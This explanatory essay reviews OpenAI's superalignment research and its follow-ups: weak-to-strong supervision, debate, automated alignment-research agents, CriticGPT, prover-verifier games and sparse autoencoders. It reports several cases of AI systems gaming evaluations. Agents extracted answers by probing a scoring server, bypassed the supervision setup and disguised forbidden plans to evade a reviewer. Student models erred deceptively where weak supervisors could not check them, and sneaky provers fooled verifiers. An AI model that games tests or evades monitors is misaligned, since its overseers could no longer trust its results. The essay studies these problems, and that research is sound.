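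Another experiment suggested that training on weak labels can make correct answers easier to find inside a model, even when it makes the model's own answers worse. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the answers to language tasks from a large model's final internal activations. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had learned from weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The probe was trained on correct labels, so the experiment only hinted at where to look for a method that uses weak labels alone.

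Most of the other ideas the team tried did little or nothing. These included:

- standard techniques to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely;
- averaging the model's weights over the course of training;
- asking the student to give consistent answers to reworded questions;
- keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, which helped only when the labels were very bad.

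The researchers had not tuned these methods carefully, so some may deserve another try. Still, no single method worked on all three tasks.

### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues were most concerned that future models may copy people more easily than GPT-4 copied smaller models. Language models become good at predicting what people will say because they learn from text that people wrote, but nobody had trained GPT-4 to predict what a small language model would say. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This made weak supervision look better than it might with human supervisors, whose mistakes a superhuman system could probably predict very well.

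The team tested an extreme version of this worry by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Generalization almost disappeared. With plain finetuning, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although results varied a lot between tasks. The test exaggerates the danger, because a superhuman system would not usually find the rater's opinion written into the question. But it shows that the good results on language tasks depended on the student being bad at copying the supervisor.

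The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In a simpler experiment, the researchers gave students two sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student could ignore random mistakes and did much better than its labels, but it improved very little on labels whose mistakes followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. Human errors often follow patterns, so I see no good reason to expect them to be as easy to ignore as random ones. The raters in Leike's example, who prefer answers that sound true to them, make a consistent mistake that a capable model could learn.

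The other main limit is that GPT-4, as the student, had probably seen discussions of many of the test questions, or close variants of them, in training. The largest models could often do nearly as well as finetuned ones after seeing only five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, which suggests that this knowledge was easy to draw out. A superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in human writing, and could be harder to draw out.

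The team tested this with image-recognition models. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, labelled photographs for two newer student models that had learned from unlabelled images and never seen the categories. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. The second, stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. So weak supervision can draw out abilities for which a model saw no labels in training. The experiment did not show that this holds for abilities beyond people's own, since people can sort photographs well.

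The researchers also tested a case where people can label easy problems correctly but cannot label hard ones at all. They finetuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest they did about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, however, large models often did well after training only on easy examples. If checking a superhuman system's work is more like hard chess than like those language tasks, correct labels on easy cases will not be enough.

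All of these experiments assumed that the student had no reason to mislead anyone. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues wrote that their plan relied on pretrained models being capable but having no long-term goals of their own, so the models would not start out deceiving their supervisors. They also assumed that the first systems able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman. They did not claim that these assumptions were true, and said that people should test them. The superalignment plan relied on validation and stress tests to find deception, so weak-to-strong training was never meant to make a model safe by itself.

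A closer test would use human supervisors. The paper suggested having people with the knowledge of eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest available models, then checking whether the results resembled those from small-model supervisors. The team had not done this, so the paper did not test its central analogy between small models and human supervisors.

### From supervision to "control"

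In these experiments, the weak supervisor only labelled a set of examples before the student's training, a much smaller role than many news stories suggested. It did not watch the student at work, block its outputs or correct its behaviour. The researchers measured how often the student answered correctly, and did not test whether a weaker model could stop a stronger one from doing harm.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) nevertheless said that a less advanced network could prevent a more advanced one from generating harmful output. The Decoder used the heading "GPT-2 monitors GPT-4", which got both the supervisor's identity and its job wrong. A report excerpted on Slashdot also identified the supervisor as GPT-2. BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* described using "dumber AI to train and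 contain the smarter AI". It was right about the training, but the experiment did not involve containment.

Gizmodo reported that training large models with smaller ones gave higher accuracy than human training in several cases, but the paper made no such comparison. It found that the large models did better than the small models supervising them and usually worse than copies trained on correct labels, which in the reward-modelling task were human preferences. Gizmodo did say that OpenAI was not presenting the work as a solution. O'Sullivan (2023), *OpenAI’s Attempts to Stop Future AI Going Rogue Has Had Mixed Results*, has a headline that fits the results better than most.

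The language of control that journalists used came from OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI asked whether researchers could use generalization "to control strong models with weak supervisors", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's authors, repeated the question in *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a post on his website, For Our Posterity. The paper also described the general problem as one of weak supervisors controlling much smarter models. In that context, control meant getting a model to use its full ability on the task its supervisor intended. A reader who took it to mean restraining an uncooperative machine would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had tested this.

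## Have other researchers built on the team's ideas, and do they work?

Other researchers quickly built on the team's weak-to-strong experiments. AMiner, an academic index, lists 267 citations of the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, though some of the citing papers mention it only in passing and other indexes will give different totals. The follow-up work includes a replication, several proofs, tests designed to expose weaknesses and, in 2026, experiments in which AI agents tried to improve on the original methods.

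The replication mattered because OpenAI had run its main experiments on models that outsiders could not obtain. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the much larger Llama 3 8B, and found weak-to-strong generalization consistently across 21 language datasets. Its attempts to improve the results, which included changing the loss function and using probes in several ways, mostly failed. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

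### When a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues showed that a student often outperforms its supervisor but did not prove when it must. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved such a result for tasks where the model predicts a number:

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

Here t stands for the true answers, w for the weak supervisor's answers, and s for the student's answers after training on w. The distance d is the average squared difference between two sets of answers. In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues call this disagreement the misfit.

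Suppose a small model predicts how many stars reviewers gave to films, with an average squared error of 1.0. A large model trains on those predictions, and the misfit between its predictions and the small model's is 0.4. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the large model's error is at most 0.6.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Among all the functions the student can learn, training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels.
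- Those functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.
- The true answers are in the set, so the student could learn the task perfectly from correct labels.

The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of answers as a point. Training takes the student to the point nearest the supervisor among those available to the student. The truth is also available, as is every point on the straight line from the student to the truth. No step along that line can bring the student closer to the supervisor, because the student is already at the nearest available point. So the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth must be at least a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

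A second theorem relaxes the first and third assumptions but adds error terms that shrink as the student improves and sees more labels. Convexity holds if training adjusts only a model's last layer, whereas OpenAI's main experiments adjusted the whole model. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to classification by replacing squared error with cross-entropy and measuring the misfit accordingly.

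The result is attractive because researchers can calculate the misfit without knowing the correct answers, whereas PGR requires them. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement closely matched the misfit. But nobody can confirm the third assumption without the correct answers, and if it is false, a large misfit may only mean that the student learned the task badly.

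The theorem also makes the OpenAI team's worry about imitation precise. If a student can reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The same would be true of a superhuman system that could predict its human raters perfectly.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how similar examples might stop a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a crude supervisor labels any film review containing "incredible" as favourable. It will mislabel a review that calls the film an incredible waste of time. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy this mistake without also mislabelling the many similar reviews that the supervisor correctly labelled unfavourable.

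Their proof assumes that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. They tested it on IMDb film reviews with a supervisor that counted only the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of each review.

| Reviews containing the supervisor's words | Supervisor's error | Highest student error predicted by the theory | Student's actual error, worst of five runs |
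|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes on unfavourable reviews and did slightly worse than the supervisor on favourable ones. The theory had guaranteed an improvement only on unfavourable reviews. The student also classified reviews containing neither word, which the supervisor had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. The test is encouraging but small, and Lang and colleagues needed correct labels to check whether their conditions held.

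Those conditions look harder to meet for the mistakes that worried Leike. If reviewers miss one security flaw in a large program, they will probably miss similar flaws in similar programs. The mislabelled examples then have mostly mislabelled neighbours, so the student can't correct them. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that, in a simplified mathematical setting, a student trained on weak labels can either succeed or end up guessing at random.

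### Mistakes where the supervisor cannot see them

A student can score well on average and still fail mainly on questions its supervisor cannot judge. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when a model has to satisfy two conflicting goals.

They began with reward modelling. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 4,000 examples to pick the less harmful of two replies, then used it to label another 4,000 for training a larger model. In one version, they also trained the larger model on 4,000 examples of helpful replies, though being helpful sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm. In another, they directly rewarded it for favouring the harmful reply more strongly whenever it already preferred that reply.

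The second goal made the student miss some questions it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues defined the deception score as the share of these new mistakes that fell on questions the strong model "knew" and the weak one did not. A model "knew" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%.

Every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models directly on preferences, including newer models such as Mistral-7B. Placing an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the scores only partly. Using only the labels that the supervisor got right with high confidence did not help.

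"Deception" is a strong word for this. Even if the new mistakes were random, some would be on questions that only the strong model had the knowledge to answer, so a positive score is weak evidence of deception. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing, for one supervisor, that the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

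A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are often wrong or split almost evenly on questions it does not know, so they do little to stop a conflicting goal from changing the student's answers. Removing those labels would not help, because the student would then have no training examples from that area. Yang and colleagues acknowledged a similar ambiguity in a version of the experiment with only one goal, where they could not distinguish deception from the effect of bad labels.

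But the danger for a developer is much the same under either explanation. A supervisor who checked the student only on familiar questions would find too few of its mistakes, and the problem would get worse as the student became more capable.

### Better labels through debate, or without people

One response is to help the weak supervisor judge better before the student learns from it. Debate is one way to do this. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The idea dates from 2018, before the superalignment team existed, but later researchers combined it with the team's setup. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argued over whether answers to science questions were correct. A weak model read their final arguments and labelled the answers, and a strong student trained on those labels.

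More recent work supports the idea under some conditions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI judge in place of human raters. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. They compared showing the judge one model's answer alone, adding an opponent's response, and adding a further reply. Each added turn kept the judge more reliable during training and made the trained model more accurate.

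With a normal judge, the further reply made no difference. This fits the purpose of debate, since a judge that can already solve the problem has little need for the arguments. The researchers called the evidence for extra turns tentative. After a single exchange, the handicapped judge was still much less reliable than the normal one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which cites the OpenAI experiments, also reports a benefit from debate.

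A more radical approach uses no labels from the supervisor. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another. The labels must also be logically consistent, so two different answers to the same sum cannot both be labeled correct.

Wen and colleagues used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The assistant performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. Of the studies described so far, this one came closest to commercial practice, because it tested the method on one of a company's leading models. The study also drew on work that Burns published in 2022, before the superalignment team existed.

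Debate and internal coherence maximization can improve a model without anyone telling it what is correct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that both methods find behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, which means the supervision comes from pretraining. That explains why they can work on subjects that people have written about extensively. There is less reason to trust them on subjects where human writing is missing or wrong, because a set of labels can be perfectly coherent and still reflect a common human mistake.

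### Agents that work on weak-to-strong supervision

The superalignment team had wanted AI systems to do this kind of research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the team's own problem. The technical account is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper and had since moved to Anthropic.

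The agents had to raise the PGR of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, that learned from a smaller one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, much like the reward-modelling task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. It could run experiments, share findings and code with the others, and send its predictions to a server that returned a score.

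As a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents had some advantage in this comparison, because they could invent new methods while the people adjusted existing ones, and they put in far more hours.

The 0.97 is also less reliable than it looks because the agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted, which let them use the test data to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed their prediction for one example at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the supervisor and the student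 unnecessary. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. Their second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks, but not the methods.

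Anthropic then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the system it uses to train its commercial models. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any finetuning, which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Compare its preferences with the weak supervisor's labels and estimate when those labels are likely to be wrong.
3. Combine the two into a probability that each reply is the better one.
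4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then repeat the estimate and the training with the improved model.

On Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the first step, where the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected that their way of asking for the preferences was too simple, and said that letting the model reason first might help.

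Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the best method seems not to have been tested in production. These experiments produced no evidence that such methods can work on commercial models, though the failed trial does not rule it out.

### A test of the automated researcher

A second Anthropic project gave agents a broader set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip and learned how the resulting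 model scored on public benchmarks.

A score of 100% would have meant perfect behaviour on the benchmarks, and 0% no improvement. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for reducing flattery to 96% for reducing the exploitation of loopholes in a goal. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

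For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. If a method damaged a model's general abilities, an agent could try again, but a person's idea scored zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that preserved those abilities scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Researchers at leading companies might have done better than the human participants.

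Still, the agents could choose their own research directions. In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose the direction themselves. By August 2026, roughly when Leike had expected an automated alignment researcher to be nearly ready, agents at a company other than OpenAI could do a narrow version of the job.

The version is narrow because people still chose the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also avoided problems like scalable oversight, where progress is hard to measure. They cited Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because people might not notice their errors. Leike and Mowshowitz disagreed about a similar question in 2023, and an experiment with trusted benchmarks cannot resolve it.

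Even on these measurable problems, some agents cheated. A monitoring system, with a second check by Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. A few disguised forbidden plans to get past the automated reviewer. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

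### How close any of this comes to superhuman systems

In one of the Anthropic experiments, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples. Training on them closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

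This is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the ten behaviours, and Sonnet 5 had used the audit's scores to choose the data. The two models were also nearly equal, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The 2023 experiments covered a far wider gap.

None of these results concerns supervision beyond human ability, because in each experiment people already had correct answers or a measure of good behaviour that they trusted. The weak supervisors and judges were other models, so these experiments did not run the test with human supervisors that Burns and colleagues had proposed. Training without human labels comes closer in that it needs no human judgement during training, but Wen and colleagues still needed a comparison with human supervision to show that it worked.

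None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat on weak-to-strong supervision, a small example of people failing to foresee what capable systems would do. When the researchers patched their setup, the agents found new tricks. The researchers could still recognize the cheating because they had the correct answers and could understand the agents' methods, but they might have neither advantage with a superhuman system.

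## Did OpenAI put the team's other methods to use?

OpenAI published three more of the superalignment team's papers in June and July 2024, after dissolving the team. They covered an AI critic that helps people find bugs, a way to train models to write solutions that are easier to check, and a tool for reading a model's internal features. The critic led to a code reviewer that now checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI. There is no good public evidence that the company used the method for checkable solutions, although outsiders have speculated that it did.

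Footnotes in all three papers credit subgroups of the superalignment team, and Leike is an author of each. Here, a method's use is "documented" if OpenAI has described it and "reported" if only the press has.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) presented it as the work of the team's scalable oversight group. It was the critique model from Leike's 2023 plan, and OpenAI trained it on data from the process it used for ChatGPT.

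To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid reviewers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just caught it. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked reviewers to choose ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Each reviewer then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, and could easily tell which critiques had found the bug because they knew where it was. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. When the researchers left out the planted bugs, reviewers agreed with each other less often and the resulting critics were much worse.

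Reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They wrote shorter critiques than the models did and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. But OpenAI used these human critics' ratings to train ChatGPT, so their mistakes mattered more than an expert's would.

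OpenAI reported that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, but its two accounts differ on what they were compared with. The comparison is with human critiques in the paper's abstract, and with ChatGPT's critiques in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). These bugs were also easier for people to find, since a reviewer had already caught each one.

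CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. It did this less than ChatGPT but much more than people, and McAleese and colleagues called the rate "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 possible critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticized

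A larger m favours longer critiques, which miss less but raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which value of m would be best for training a model.

OpenAI had people start with CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than people's. A second reviewer preferred the assisted critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time, where 50% would have meant no preference.

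The critic also found mistakes outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers find problems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But the critic was clearly useful for deciding which answers people should check again.

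McAleese and colleagues never tested whether critic-assisted ratings produce a better model, because collecting ratings and training models with and without the critic was too expensive. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own into the ratings. This concern is serious because, in the weak-to-strong experiments, student models were less able to ignore consistent errors than random ones.

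### From CriticGPT to a code reviewer

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline", the process in which people rate ChatGPT's answers. In December 2025, OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) said the critic had "shaped our methods" but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The paper did not mention the labelling plan, so the evidence does not show that OpenAI completed it.

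They did describe a widely used successor to CriticGPT. Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, helped build an automatic reviewer into Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Unlike CriticGPT, which reviewed short pieces of code, the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the program. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. When it leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code 52.7% of the time. OpenAI's later developer guide, *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, recommends GPT-5.5 for the same kind of work.

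This counts as documented use of the team's line of research, though not of CriticGPT itself. The figures come from OpenAI, but the company says it relies on the reviewer every day, which is stronger evidence of use than a promising experiment.

The reviewer also makes a different trade-off from a critic meant to catch everything. Trębacz and colleagues wanted each comment to be worth the programmer's time, which they expressed as:

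value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance wastes 8, so the reviewer should leave it out. But if the flaw could waste a thousand hours, even a 1% chance would justify a comment. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore leave out warnings that people would want about a system that might be sabotaging their code. Users can instruct it to report more, but they will also get more false alarms.

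OpenAI uses separate automated checks when it trains models to write code, tuned to catch as many mistakes as possible. These checks can also use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues did not trace them to CriticGPT, so the checks don't provide the missing evidence about labelling.

People could still check most of the code the reviewer handles, one change at a time, if they had the time. Trębacz and colleagues presented the reviewer as an answer to the growing volume of code and wrote that "this work is not about preparing for a distant future". Even so, Trębacz (2025) said in a talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More than once, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour's work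 that Codex was right.

The same underlying model writes code for Codex and reviews it, so it might learn to write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to code changes. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people, which Trębacz and colleagues took as a sign that oversight was not getting meaningfully weaker. I find this only mildly reassuring, because a bug that the model writes and then misses in review doesn't affect the rate. In a separate test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's computing budget hurt its performance more on code written by the model than on code written by people.

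### Prover–verifier games

The team's "Games" group tried to make a strong model's work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that when a model was rewarded only for correct answers to school maths problems, it got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

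The researchers adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier took about a thousandth as much computation to train as the prover. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and they reward it when the verifier gives a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong solution in the sneaky role.

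Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers. In the opening round, the incorrect ones are ordinary mistakes by the prover.
2. The prover trains in both roles against that verifier. The sneaky prover eventually finds wrong solutions that score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state and begin another round. The old tricks no longer work, so the sneaky prover needs new ones.

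One problem shows how the tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would catch the first mistake but miss the second.

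The reward that worked best put convincingness first. Solutions that scored below their batch's average received a fixed penalty, even if they were correct. A solution above the average received its score as a reward if it suited the prover's role, and the same amount as a penalty if it did not. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, which worked less well. They suspected that the two provers had developed different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

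The game improved accuracy about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. If the latter raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, the game would raise it to about 70%. But people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The researchers called the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They thought they might avoid it by having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another rewrite the solution for people.

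People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, but that result came from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues described as potentially flawed. The result for helpful solutions is better supported. It is also more surprising, because only small models had checked the solutions during training. It gives some support to using a small model in place of a person, as the weak-to-strong experiments did, at least for reading school maths under time pressure.

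The results depended on the size of the gap between the models. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor tuning as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. If so, the method might fail when a system is very far ahead of the people checking it.

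The method also needs correct answers for training, and the researchers tested it on only one set of problems, all of which people can solve. They hoped models trained this way would also write clearly on questions without known answers, but did not test this. They warned that training a model's reasoning to look good to a checker could make the model better at hiding its intentions.

### The "universal verifier"

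In September 2024, an outside article, Weights & Biases' *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight*, speculated from a published paper that prover–verifier games might be at the core of o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model.

The following year, before GPT-5's release, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated the quality of a model's output. Second-hand accounts described it as a language model that researched another model's answers and graded them. The main press report behind those accounts was paywalled, and the technical details remained unclear.

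Some people thought the verifier explained how an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* disputed this and argued that the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty was more important. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three researchers behind the result described general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks. A universal verifier would fit that description, but so would other methods.

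OpenAI reportedly uses the universal verifier, but there is no evidence that it uses prover–verifier games. The shared word "verifier" does not establish a link between the two, because they would do different jobs. Kirchner and colleagues already knew the correct answers and used a weak verifier to make solutions readable. The universal verifier, as described, would judge the quality of answers where no answer key exists. A company could use it to make answers more accurate without making them easier for people to check.

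If the verifier did contribute to the olympiad result, it helped with problems that are hard for software to grade but that expert mathematicians can mark. That would be a step beyond school maths, but not supervision of work that people can't judge.

### Reading features inside GPT-4

The team's interpretability group worked on the superalignment plan's proposal to look inside a model for signs of deception. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) improved an existing tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people might recognize. A feature might respond to a particular phrase or to text in a certain language.

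The tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to compress and rebuild the larger model's activity:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the language model, and W₁ turns it into scores for a much longer list of possible features. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W₂ then rebuilds the original numbers from the few features that remain, and b is a learned offset. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only k features can be active at once, each is more likely to represent one recognizable thing.

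Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. In their tests of large autoencoders without countermeasures, up to 90% of features stopped responding to any input, but only 7% did in this one. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. A person reading the features would therefore miss much of what GPT-4 relies on.

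Explanations of the features can also be misleading. In earlier work on neurons, one feature responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well. Gao and colleagues used stricter tests, including 61 sets of examples for distinctions people already understood. Those tests can show whether an autoencoder finds familiar concepts, but a superhuman system might use concepts that nobody knows to test for.

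The June 2024 paper describes research on GPT-4 but no use of sparse autoencoders in a product or in a decision to release one. OpenAI may have used them later, so a grade of "no evidence of use" would be premature without examining its later interpretability work.

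## Why did the team break up?

OpenAI published the team's last papers in the summer of 2024, after the team had broken up. Former employees, reporters and outside commentators have offered four explanations. OpenAI may have put its products first, the team may have suffered for its leader's part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, the company's leaders may have wanted a different kind of safety research, or the researchers may have stopped trusting those leaders. The evidence best fits a combination of commercial priorities and company politics. OpenAI had other uses for its chips, and after November 2023 the team had nobody powerful enough to argue for a larger share. Distrust helps explain why so many researchers quit, but it doesn't explain why the team was short of chips.

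### From the firing of Altman to the end of the team

Sutskever had turned against Altman before the team existed. In May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he also spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for the board.

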